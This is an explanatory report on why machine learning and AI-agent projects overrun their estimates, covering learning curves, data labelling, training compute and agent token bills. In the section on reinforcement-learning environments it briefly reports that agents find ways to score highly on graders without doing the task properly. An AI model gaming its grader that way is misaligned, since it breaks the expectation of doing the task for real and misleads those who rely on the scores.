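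These three studies predate most of today's work with large language models, but newer research reports the same difficulty. *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (Romao, Villamizar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 papers on running machine learning projects in short, flexible cycles. The main challenge was estimating effort, which ten of the papers raised. Preparing data and training models often take longer than a two-week sprint, and each step depends on the one before, so the same task can reappear in sprint after sprint. Only one of the 27 papers tested its ideas in an experiment.

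*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company, from June to November 2025. A university team built models to recognise scam messages and unsafe websites and to read messages from screenshots. Within the first two of six sprints, the team had a scam detector that outperformed the company's existing one. The complete system went into use, but team members still found the machine learning work hard to estimate. The company's representative called unpredictability "the only pain" that no method had solved. This was one project with 12 respondents, and one of the researchers helped to run it, but it suggests that estimating is difficult even when a project goes well.

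These studies show that practitioners find machine learning work hard to estimate. None of them compares estimated and actual costs across finished machine learning projects, so they don't show how large the overruns are or whether they exceed those of ordinary software.

### Why more data may not be enough

One reason for the difficulty is that a model's accuracy doesn't improve in proportion to the data. A common formula for the learning curve, the relation between a model's error and the amount of training data, is:

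Error = c + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples. The second term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the team adds data. Its starting size depends on a, and how fast it falls depends on b. The constant c is the error that remains however much data the team adds.

Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. That is about 7 times if b is 0.35, 10 times if it is 0.30 and 16 times if it is 0.25. A planner who guesses 0.35 when the true value is 0.25 will budget for less than half the data needed, and each additional example may cost money to collect and label.

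The constant c can matter even more. Some error remains because the inputs lack the necessary information. For example, billing records don't show that a customer is about to move abroad, so a model that uses them to predict which customers will leave will miss some. Inconsistent labels have a similar effect. One participant in the interviews by Nahar, Zhou and colleagues had given several labelling companies the same unclear specification and got back widely different labels. If one in ten qualified people would label any given example differently from the rest, and a single person labels each test example, even the best possible model will appear wrong 10% of the time.

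Suppose a model has an error of 12% and the customer wants 8%. The table shows how many times the present amount of data the team would need:

| Error that data cannot remove | b = 0.35 | b = 0.30 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 6% | 23 | 39 | 81 |
| 8% or more | impossible | impossible | impossible |

A small pilot may not reveal which row applies. Suppose a team measures errors of about 20% with 1,000 examples, 17% with 2,000 and 14% with 4,000. Two curves fit these results: one with b = 0.25 and no permanent error, and one with b = 0.39 and a permanent error of 6%. Between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, they differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to detect with an ordinary test set. But reaching an error of 8% takes 39,000 examples on the first curve and 147,000 on the second. An error of 5% would take 256,000 examples on the first curve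 and is impossible on the second, where the error never falls below 6%.

The team can sometimes lower c by adding a new kind of input, clarifying the labelling rules or changing the model. It usually has to try these ideas to find out whether they work.

### How many experiments it takes

Suppose each experiment has the same probability, p, of reaching the target, whatever happened in the others. The team then needs 1/p experiments on average, or ten if p is 0.1.

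The distribution of the number of experiments needed is heavily right-skewed. When p is 0.1, the median is 7 experiments, and there is about a one-in-ten chance of needing more than 22. The most likely number is one, because there is a 10% chance that the first experiment succeeds, but only a 9% chance that the first fails and the second succeeds. A planner who used the most likely value would budget for one experiment.

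The team doesn't know p, the chance that an experiment succeeds, and this uncertainty raises the expected number of experiments. If p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, the expected number is 20 in the first case and about 3 in the second, which averages to more than 11. Using the average p of 0.2 would give an estimate of only five.

The target may also be out of reach. Suppose the team is initially 80% sure that it is achievable, and that each experiment has a 20% chance of success if it is. After ten failed experiments, the team should be only 30% sure, and the chance that the next experiment succeeds has dropped from 16% to 6%. Ten weeks of work on an ordinary project normally leave less to do, but ten weeks of failed experiments are a reason to expect more work than before, or to give up. If there is any chance that the target is impossible, the expected number of experiments is infinite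 unless the team sets a limit.

Real experiments aren't independent. A team may learn something from a failure that raises p for the next attempt. But teams tend to try their most promising ideas first, so p may fall as the search continues. Either way, the length of one experiment is much easier to estimate than the number required.

### Language-model products and AI agents

Many teams now build on an existing language model instead of training their own. This saves work, but they still have to try different models, prompts (the instructions given to the model) and retrieval systems (which find documents for the model to use) to find a combination that performs well enough.

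Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on such products. The interviewees could often see that a product was failing but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval system or the model was responsible. The study was about evaluation, not cost estimates, but a team that can't locate a fault has to guess at the remedy, so each attempt is less likely to work.

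Early progress on these products can be misleading. According to The Decoder, a LinkedIn team had 80% of a language-model product working within a month but took another four months to reach 95%. At the pace of the first month, the last 15 percentage points would have taken less than a week. The engineers had not expected to spend so long on refinement, CIO Dive reports, and their guidelines for judging answers kept growing because good answers were hard to define. The 80% seems to describe progress towards the team's own target, not accuracy on a fixed test, so the two stages may not be strictly comparable.

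AI agents can now run many experiments at once, which shortens the search but doesn't reduce the number of experiments. If p is 0.1 and agents run ten experiments at a time, the team needs 1.5 rounds on average instead of ten. But it pays for the computing for about 15 experiments instead of ten, because the agents finish each round even when fewer experiments would have been enough. More capable agents may also choose better experiments, so a success rate from last year's projects may be too low, though no agent can extract information that the data don't contain.

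AI tools shorten the programming, so they may also make the experiments, the uncertain part of a project, a larger share of what a planner has to estimate. That will happen if other teams save as much time as the students who built a programming assistant, but Neves and colleagues call that case an early signal, not a benchmark.

### Why fixed-price contracts fit badly

A fixed-price contract commits the supplier to a result at a stated cost. In machine learning, the supplier may not know what result is possible or what it will cost. This is why the practitioners Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed had trouble agreeing with clients on effort, cost or accuracy.

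Suppose each experiment costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance of success. A price of $100,000 covers the expected ten experiments, but the supplier has a 35% chance of needing more and losing money. To reduce that risk to 10%, it has to charge $220,000, more than twice the expected cost. If the chance of success is really 5%, the supplier still has a 32% chance of losing money at the higher price.

Competition makes this worse, because the supplier with the most hopeful view of p can offer the lowest bid, and may later save money by delivering a weaker model. An accuracy requirement in the contract gives the customer only partial protection. Eight of the 45 people in the same interviews described models that looked promising on the data provided but performed worse on real data, which turned out to be different. The contract would have to specify who pays for the extra work in that case.

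Paying for a limited number of experiments is often more suitable. If the customer agrees to pay for up to ten, and p is 0.1, the work will take 6.5 experiments on average and reach the target 65% of the time. The customer bears the risk of failure, but knows the most it can lose. Some of those interviewed similarly recommended setting aside a fixed period for research at the start. A fixed price can still work for more predictable parts, such as building the user interface.

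### Whether most AI projects fail

Several widely quoted figures suggest that most AI projects fail, but none of them measures cost overruns.

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 65 experts about why AI projects fail. One finding was that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring data. RAND recommends that, before starting, leaders be ready to commit a team to a problem for at least a year. The report often appears alongside the claim that as many as 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. According to ITPro, the report cites other research for that figure, since RAND's interviews can't show how often projects fail.

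Nahar, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2020 claim by the research company Gartner that 53% of AI projects don't make it from prototype to production. Gartner's 53% was probably the share that do, which would mean 47% don't. Both versions count prototypes that never went into use, whatever they cost. A company may drop a prototype because the model is inaccurate or because its priorities have changed.

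According to Fortune (2025), *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA initiative, found that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Rapid revenue growth is a demanding definition of success for a pilot, which a company usually runs to find out whether something is worth doing. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of cost estimates, since a pilot could cost five times its estimate and still be among the 5%, or come in under budget, save employees some time and still fall outside it.

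A planner therefore can't use any of these percentages to set an allowance for overruns. If a team with a $200,000 budget stops after spending $50,000 because it learns that its data can't support the target, the project would count as a failure by most of these definitions, even though it didn't go over budget.

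## What data preparation costs

A machine learning team can't tell whether its data will support the target until it has collected and prepared the data. Planners often assume that this work takes 80% of a project's time. The evidence for this figure is weak, and the true share varies so much that an estimator learns more by examining each step of the work.

### Finding, joining and cleaning data

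Finding data takes little time if the company already has what it needs, but can take most of the project if it doesn't. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health, farming and credit. Of these, 74% had collected data from scratch, and some had given up on projects as a result. Existing data may also be unsuitable. One American team trained a clean-energy model on satellite data from the northeastern United States, but couldn't use it in the intended place because the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. A team also doesn't know at the start how many examples it needs, because that depends on how much the model improves as data is added.

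Getting permission to use data involves more waiting than work. Legal and licensing teams often have a say, according to Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*. Nahar and colleagues found in their synthesis of 50 practitioner studies that companies' own privacy and security policies also restrict what teams can use. An estimator can't predict someone else's decision, and a refusal may change the plan. In a survey of business school graduates that Jermyn, Dixon and Read describe in *Preparing Clean Views of Data for Data Mining*, about half of the schools wouldn't release their address lists and sent out the questionnaires themselves.

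Data sources that look compatible can be hard to join because the same field may mean different things in different systems, and working out the difference takes knowledge that nobody wrote down. In one project that Sambasivan and colleagues describe, the times in a power plant's records didn't match those in the satellite data, and the team couldn't easily tell why because it didn't own the sensors. Altman (2002), in *ETL Survey Yields Eye-opening Results*, reported that matching up fields typically took nearly three months longer than planned, and that the median data migration project cost 13.5 times its budget. These preliminary results come from a press release that doesn't give the number of respondents, and the median is far above what other records of IT projects show. The survey therefore supports little more than the claim that estimates run low.

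How much cleaning the data need depends on their use. In the business school survey, an incomplete address was good enough to show which country a graduate lived in, but not to post a questionnaire. In figures from Croatia's central bank, a dash could mean zero or a missing value. Blank fields are easy to count in advance, but wrong values aren't, and it takes some thought to see that "PA Abeco" and "Peter Abeko" are the same person. Teams also usually clean data more than once. Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2003) point out in *Data Preparation for Data Mining* that the first attempt at analysis often shows that the data need more cleaning.

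### A labelling budget

Many models learn from examples that people have labelled, such as messages marked as scams or as harmless. Someone first has to write instructions for the labellers. The time this takes is hard to estimate because difficult cases turn up gradually. If one message in 500 is difficult in a particular way, a trial batch of 200 has a 67% chance of containing no such messages, but a full set of 50,000 will contain about 100.

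Some questions have no agreed answer. A practitioner in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong 10 to 15% of the time, and that two people could judge the same claim differently.

A planner with 50,000 messages might budget for two people to label each one, at a minute per label. That comes to 1,667 hours. But the labellers will disagree on some of the messages, say 15%, and a more senior person will need about two minutes to rule on each. The customer may also decide, after seeing the first model, that pushy but legal advertising isn't a scam. If the new instructions mean labelling 40% of the messages again, the work grows as follows:

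| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 50,000 messages × 2 people × 1 minute | 1,667 |
| Rulings on disagreements | 7,500 messages × 2 minutes | 250 |
| Labelling again after the change | 20,000 messages × 2 people × 1 minute | 667 |
| Total | | about 2,580 |

The total is 55% above the plan, even though each label took a minute, as planned. If the labellers disagree just as often the second time, rulings add another 100 hours. If each label takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the total in the table rises to 3,750 hours, or 2.25 times the plan.

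A trial batch reduces the uncertainty. Two people can each label the same 200 messages in about seven hours of combined work, which shows how long a label takes. If they disagree on 15% of the messages, the disagreement rate for the full set is probably between 10 and 20%, which means 167 to 333 hours spent settling disagreements.

The trial won't show whether the customer will change the definition of a scam. To limit that risk, the team can train a rough model on the first 5,000 messages and show it to the customer before labelling the rest. Relabelling 40% of 5,000 messages takes 67 hours instead of 667.

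### Checking, maintenance and data cascades

The time needed for checking depends on what the checks find, because a bad batch goes back to an earlier stage. Some faults are also hard to find. If the instructions are wrong, two careful labellers will make the same mistake, so comparing their labels won't reveal it. Testing the model may not reveal it either, because teams usually test on examples they set aside from the same data. If a fault affects all the examples, the test score can look good until the team uses the model on new cases.

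Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a data problem whose harmful effects build up over time. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for about 75 minutes each. They found that 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% had experienced two or more in a given project. The researchers identified four main causes:

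| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data or changed | 55% | Small movements of traffic cameras stopped a system from detecting violations |
| The team knew too little about the field | 43% | Patrols rejected a model's predicted poaching sites, and most past attacks turned out to be missing from its data |
| The people collecting data had other priorities | 32% | Field workers forgot to reset a GPS app, which recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
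| Poor documentation | 21% | Collaborators changed the data format, and a medical robotics team lost four months of data |

Problems of the first kind took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the system was in use. By then a team may have to collect new data, and the delay affects every later stage. Prevention can be much cheaper. An aquaculture team rescued a large dataset from a rare ocean expedition because its field notes were detailed enough to include the time of a lunch break.

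These percentages show how common cascades were among the interviewees. The effects ranged from wasted time to abandoned projects, but the researchers didn't measure them in hours or money. They recruited people partly through personal contacts and chose fields where good data are scarce. A company that predicts sales from its own records may have fewer problems.

Maintenance is hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly the world changes. Sensors wear out, customers change their behaviour and new laws make old data irrelevant. Past budgets may be a poor guide, since many organisations skip this work. Respondents to the survey in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* reported that only 39% of their models in use were monitored.

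### Whether preparation takes 80% of the time

The claim that data preparation takes 80% of the work is older than the job of data scientist. Jermyn and colleagues, writing around the end of the 1990s, called 60 to 80% "conventional wisdom" and cited a single conference paper from 1997. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2003 that cleaning and preparation take about 80% of "data engineering effort", which is only part of a project, and gave no source. The best early evidence is a poll of 187 data miners, whose median answer was 65 to 70% (Piatetsky-Shapiro, *Poll Results*, 2003).

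A newer version of the claim comes from misreading a survey. The blog post *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020) traces the figure from an IBM marketing page through a Harvard Business Review post and another IBM post to a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data preparation services. CrowdFlower asked about 80 data scientists what they spent the most time doing, and 60% said cleaning and organising data, while 19% said collecting it. Forbes, which Guess quotes, reported that data scientists spend 60% of their time on cleaning and 19% on collecting, or around 80% in total. But the percentages were shares of people, not of hours. With six answers to choose from, someone's biggest task could take as little as 17% of their time.

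In most surveys that did cover shares of time, the figures were much lower. Munson surveyed 57 practitioners in 2010 and early 2011 for *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, and compared the results with an earlier Rexer Analytics survey of 265 data miners. The blog post gives figures from a 2018 survey by Kaggle, a data science website. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists’ Time, Survey Finds* and VentureBeat's *What are data scientists’ biggest concerns* describe surveys by the software company Anaconda.

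| Survey | Activities included | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets poll, 2003 | Cleaning and preparation | 65–70% |
| Rexer Analytics | Accessing and preparing data | 36% |
| Munson, 2010–11 | Collection and preparation | 40% |
| Kaggle, 2018 | Gathering and cleaning | about 26% |
| Anaconda, 2020 | Loading and cleaning | about 45% |
| Anaconda, 2022 | Preparation and cleansing | 38% |
| *Naming the Pain*, 2022 | Collection and preprocessing, including labelling | 34% |

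*Naming the Pain* (2024) surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries about how they divided their effort among seven stages. On average, preprocessing took 18%, problem understanding 17%, data collection 16% and model creation 16%. Evaluation, deployment and monitoring took the remaining third. Data collection and preprocessing together took 34%, about twice the share of model creation but well short of 80%.

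Survey results differ partly because surveys define data preparation differently. In Munson's results, preparation alone took 20% of the time. Adding collection brings that to 40%, and adding rescaling and selecting the model's inputs, which many people also call preparation, brings it to about 50%. Surveys of data scientists may also leave out work done by other people. If a company pays an outside firm for 2,580 hours of labelling, those hours belong in the project's budget but aren't part of any data scientist's working week.

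All of these figures are also people's own estimates, not logged hours. In CrowdFlower's survey, 76% called data preparation the least enjoyable part of their work, and tedious work may seem to take longer than it does. Asking people to divide 100% among seven stages could instead lower the estimate for preparation, because people who are unsure may give each stage a similar share. None of the surveys used a random sample, so the fall from the 2003 poll to the later figures doesn't prove that preparation has become quicker.

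An average share is a poor basis for a budget. Munson found that only four of the 57 respondents described a project in which the longest and shortest stages were within 15 percentage points of each other as shares of project time. Most projects spent much more time on one or two stages than on the rest, and those stages varied from project to project. The estimate also depends heavily on the percentage chosen. If everything except data work will take 100 days, a share of 34% implies 52 days of data work, and a share of 80% implies 400.

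### Labelling by models

AI tools have made some of this work easier. In *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI* (2025), an industry survey, 79% of analysts said combining data sources had become easier in the past year. Analysts in the UK still spent about 11 hours a week collecting and preparing data.

Language models can also do the labelling, which changes the budget for the 50,000 messages. If a model labels them all and gets 8% wrong, 4,000 labels are wrong, and nobody knows which. One person checking every label at a minute each would need 833 hours, half the hours in the original plan. Checking only the 10,000 labels with the lowest confidence scores would take 167 hours. If those include three-quarters of the errors, 1,000 wrong labels remain.

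The saving therefore depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which the team has to measure on messages people have labelled. For 1,000 messages, with two labels each and rulings on 15%, this takes about 38 hours. The larger benefit may come when the instructions change, because the model can relabel all the messages without 667 hours of human work. People would still have to check a sample of the new labels.

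Models can also write the examples. Such synthetic data can reduce the need to collect real data and get permission to use them, but may lack the features that make real cases difficult. Sambasivan and colleagues describe eye-disease models trained on clean images that failed when real images had small specks of dust on them. A few practitioners added noisy or artificially altered images to make their models more robust. A team that does this still needs real images to test whether it worked.

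### Experts and training environments

As ordinary labels get cheaper, AI companies are paying experts for data that models can't yet produce reliably. A program can test whether code runs, but there is no automatic test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies pay professionals to write example answers and detailed grading criteria.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) describes this work in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). One writer joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

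The price of an expert's time is hard to predict. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate in October. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' advertised pay for roles open to US residents. In early December 2026, the rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. If 1,000 tasks take three hours each to write and one hour to review, the wages come to $96,000 at the lower rate and $1.2 million at the higher one. But the cheaper workers may be less qualified, and the platforms add their own charges.

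Companies that train AI agents also buy environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts tasks and a program grades the results. Copies of websites for this purpose often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Barber and Denain, in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Few other companies will spend that much, but anyone who trains an agent for a particular job needs tasks and a way to grade them.

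The cost of an environment includes revising it as well as building it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry and report that agents find ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Preventing this takes many rounds of revision, and quality is hard to maintain as more people write tasks. Nobody knows how many rounds a grader will need until agents have tried to exploit it.

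Mechanize, a company that sells environments, argues that buyers should spend more on each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, it calculates that training on one task costs $480 in computing per run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize benefits if buyers accept this argument, but its figures show why checking tasks is worthwhile. If 10% of 1,000 tasks are faulty, the developer wastes $240,000 of computing on them over five runs. It could spend up to $240 checking each of the 1,000 tasks without losing money, provided the checks caught every fault before training.

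## Why computing bills exceed the plan

A planner who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can usually estimate the cost of one training run to within a factor of two or three. But a project needs many runs besides the final one. Once the system is in use, the bill also depends on how much computing each task takes and how many tasks people give it.

### The cost of one training run

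The standard formula for training a language model is:

Computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token of training text, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those are included in the calculation.

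To convert operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = computation / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations. The Nvidia H800, a chip common in China, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25% utilisation, the run takes about 67,400 chip-hours, or 11 days on 256 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $135,000.

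Planners seldom know the utilisation or the price exactly. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 in their estimates for two Chinese companies. The same run would cost $72,000 at the favourable end of both ranges and $337,000 at the unfavourable end.

Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20% in one part of their article and 1 to 10% in another. At 5%, the same number of operations costs five times as much as at 25%.

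### What the formula leaves out

Here is what the whole project might cost for the same model:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | As calculated | $135,000 |
| Lost work and restarts | 10 hardware failures, each costing four hours | $20,000 |
| Experiments | 40 small runs, each a twentieth of the final run | $270,000 |
| Repeated run | The team finds a fault in the data too late | $135,000 |
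| Idle chips | One week between runs | $86,000 |
| Evaluation | 30 versions, 2,000 test runs each, $1 per run | $60,000 |
| Staff | Five people for four months at $15,000 a month | $300,000 |
| Total | | about $1 million |

The total is about 7.5 times the cost of the final run, although the formula was accurate for that run. The number of experiments is especially hard to predict. The team could avoid paying for idle chips by renting chips only when it needs them, but they might not be available then.

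Evaluation used to be a small part of the computing bill, but testing an agent means paying for it to attempt whole tasks. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming tasks, or 16,000 runs in all. They write that the expense limited how many models they could include.

### How much AI companies spend on experiments

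Denain and Wu work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. They compared the cost of final training runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development:

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | R&D computing per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
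| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

A final run here means the run that produced a model's released version, so Epoch AI doesn't count the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. The rest of the money went on those runs, other experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Staff costs are extra, and Epoch AI lists them separately in its breakdowns of company spending.

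If the $135,000 run made up the same share of computing costs as the final runs did at these companies, computing for the whole project would cost between $600,000 and $1.4 million. A company that adapts an existing model by a known method should need far fewer experiments, so the ratios are a poor guide for most business projects. They also don't show that the three companies exceeded their plans, because a company that budgets for experiments can spend ten times the cost of its final run and stay within budget.

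The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before going public, but the costs of the final runs are Epoch's estimates. The final runs' share of MiniMax's total depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's training cost, the share falls to about 12%.

Companies that can copy what works elsewhere should need to experiment less. MiniMax's high share fits this idea, but Z.ai's low share doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The shares may also have changed since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

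Each operation also costs more in an experiment than in a final run, because chips sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs or decide what to try next. During a long final run, the team keeps the chips busy. A planner who counts only the operations in the planned experiments will therefore underestimate their cost.

### What scaling laws can forecast

Before paying for a large run, developers usually predict its result with a scaling law. Scaling laws give a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, from the number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D. A common form is:

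Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This is the learning curve for training data with an added term for the size of the model. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The developer trains a series of small models, fits the five constants to the results and uses them to predict the loss of the large model.

Suppose the small runs give E = 1.7, A = 400, α = 0.34, B = 410 and β = 0.28. The $135,000 model has a predicted loss of 2.04. Spending ten times as much, with the increase split equally between parameters and data, lowers the predicted loss to 1.94. Another tenfold increase, to $13.5 million, lowers it to 1.87.

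The formula also helps with decisions about running costs. A model with 5 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes the same computation to train and has a predicted loss of 2.05, which is only slightly worse, but it needs about half the computation for every token it processes in use. For a product with many users, the smaller model may be much cheaper overall.

Such predictions hold only if the large run uses the same kind of data and the same methods as the small ones. Even when a prediction is correct, a planner can't tell from it how useful the model will be, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a customer wants the model to complete particular tasks. If a task has 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 98% raises the chance of completing all of them from 36% to 67%. The scaling law doesn't predict the success rate per step, and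 later training can change it a lot.

The amount of computation in the final run isn't enough to predict a release date. Together with the number of chips, it determines how long that run takes, but the experiments before the run and the tests and corrections after it can take much longer.

### Why an agent's bill varies

A company that uses someone else's model pays for tokens instead of training runs. Its costs are fairly easy to estimate for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but harder for an agent. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a programming task as a model used in a typical conversation about code.

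Most of those tokens are input. An agent works in rounds, and in each round it might open a file, run a test or change some code. The model then rereads everything the agent has read and written so far. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, but rereading it was still the largest cost in the runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Bai and colleagues examined in detail.

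To see how this affects a bill, take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history and produces 400 tokens of output. The provider charges $0.30 per million tokens for stored text, $3.75 for new text and $15 for output:

| | 30 rounds | 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 1.17 million | 4.14 million |
| Rereading stored text | $0.33 | $1.20 |
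| New text | $0.26 | $0.48 |
| Output | $0.18 | $0.36 |
| Total cost | $0.77 | $2.04 |

Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the cost by 2.7. With steady additions like these, input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, which is slower than the "exponential" growth Bai and colleagues describe but still fast enough to put a project over budget.

Waiting can also cost money, because providers keep the stored text for a limited time, sometimes five minutes. If the agent in the example waits longer than that for approval after round 30, the provider must process 68,000 tokens again as new text. This adds about 23 cents, or 30% of the cost so far.

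Failed attempts raise the cost further. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and users retry until it does, with each success costing $1.00 and each failure $1.50, a completed task costs $1.64 on average. Failures may well cost more than successes. The models generally used more tokens on tasks that all eight failed than on tasks that all eight solved. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models can't reliably recognise when to give up.

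An agent that can call other agents is even harder to budget for. If it calls three others and each of those calls three more, 13 agents run in total. If every call to three agents becomes a call to four, the total rises to 21. Each agent may also have to read the same background material before it starts.

### How much the same task can vary

Bai and colleagues found that when a model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

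For a given task, agents were most accurate in runs of intermediate cost. In expensive runs, they more often reopened and re-edited the same files. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes similar waste in five models, some of which kept revising programs that had already passed every test. Agents could also use far more tokens in less common programming languages, partly because they struggled with the syntax.

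Estimates of human effort don't predict these costs well. Experts estimated how long each of the 500 tasks would take a professional developer. About 7% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour, and 11% of those longer tasks used fewer tokens than the average short one. A planner who converts person-hours into tokens at a fixed rate will often be badly wrong about a single task.

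Much of this variation between runs cancels out in a company's total bill. A twofold gap between the cheapest and most expensive of four runs implies that costs typically vary by about a third around their average. Over 1,000 independent runs, that would move the total by only about 1%. A bill far above the plan therefore needs another explanation. The company may have estimated the average cost from unusually easy tasks, or a change to the instructions may have made every run longer.

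The eight models are all from 2025, so their token counts are out of date. Newer agents may waste fewer tokens, but people also give them longer tasks, and the bills will grow in the same way as long as the agents reread their history.

### Whether models can forecast their own token use

Bai and colleagues also had the agents inspect each task and forecast how many tokens they would need. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation. All the models tended to forecast too low, especially for input. The forecasts may have counted each file once, although its tokens are billed again in every later round.

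Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly make the opposite error about time. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a planner clearly can't apply one correction to everything an agent forecasts.

Forecasting costs money too. A forecast by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about a third as much as the task itself, and forecasts by two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost less than 6% as much as the task and were moderately good by comparison. At that price, a forecast could be worth having as a warning that a task looks expensive, but not as a budget figure.

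*TokenCast* (2026) forecasts, during a run, how many more tokens the agent will need. The forecast changes after each call as the agent's history grows. It could help someone decide whether to stop the run, but it comes too late for a manager who has to approve the spending beforehand.

### Amazon's $1.8 million project

Small errors per task matter most when a program repeats the task many times without supervision. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) describes internal Amazon discussions reviewed by the Financial Times. The project used Claude Sonnet to match author information with product listings. It failed after exceeding its budget by 860%, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months.

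Those figures imply a budget of about $190,000. If Amazon spent the $1.8 million evenly over the five months, the project used up its budget in the third week.

Two other projects had smaller overruns. A financial auditing tool ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs, and a project to speed up deliveries cost an extra $134,000, which the company took more than two weeks to discover. Senior engineers called such mistakes "catastrophically expensive" and said similar ones in conventional systems had been "trivially cheap". When ordinary software repeats a calculation by mistake, it often uses spare capacity on a server the company already pays for. But at one cent per record, sending 5 million records to a model costs $50,000, and a faulty setting that sends each record ten times raises the bill to $500,000.

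Amazon objected that these were "small, isolated examples" and didn't reflect how its teams generally use AI. The cases do come from discussions of things that went wrong, so they don't show how often such problems occur. TechSpot doesn't report whether the listings project paid more per match than planned or ran far more matches. Either way, the five months suggest that monitoring failed as well as estimation. Amazon's engineers are working on automatic limits and up-to-date tracking of spending.

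### Surveys of AI budgets

Smaller overruns seem to be common. In September 2026 the consulting company Capgemini surveyed 500 senior executives at large companies. Its press release, *La plupart des entreprises prévoient d’adopter une stratégie d’IA multi-modèles* (2026) ("Most companies plan to adopt a multi-model AI strategy"), reports that 59% said their company had spent significantly more on AI over the past year than it had expected or budgeted. Those companies overspent by an average of 24%, and 21% of companies exceeded their AI budgets by more than 30%.

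If the other 41% were on budget on average, the mean excess for the whole sample was about 14%. The usual figure for software projects is around 30%, but the two aren't comparable. The survey covers a company's AI spending over a year, in which some projects may have cost less than planned and others may have started late.

Half of the executives said their companies approve AI spending without a clear enough view of the total cost. Only a third were confident that they could estimate indirect costs, such as supervising the AI and correcting its output. These costs don't appear on the provider's invoice, so companies could be exceeding their plans by more than executives think.

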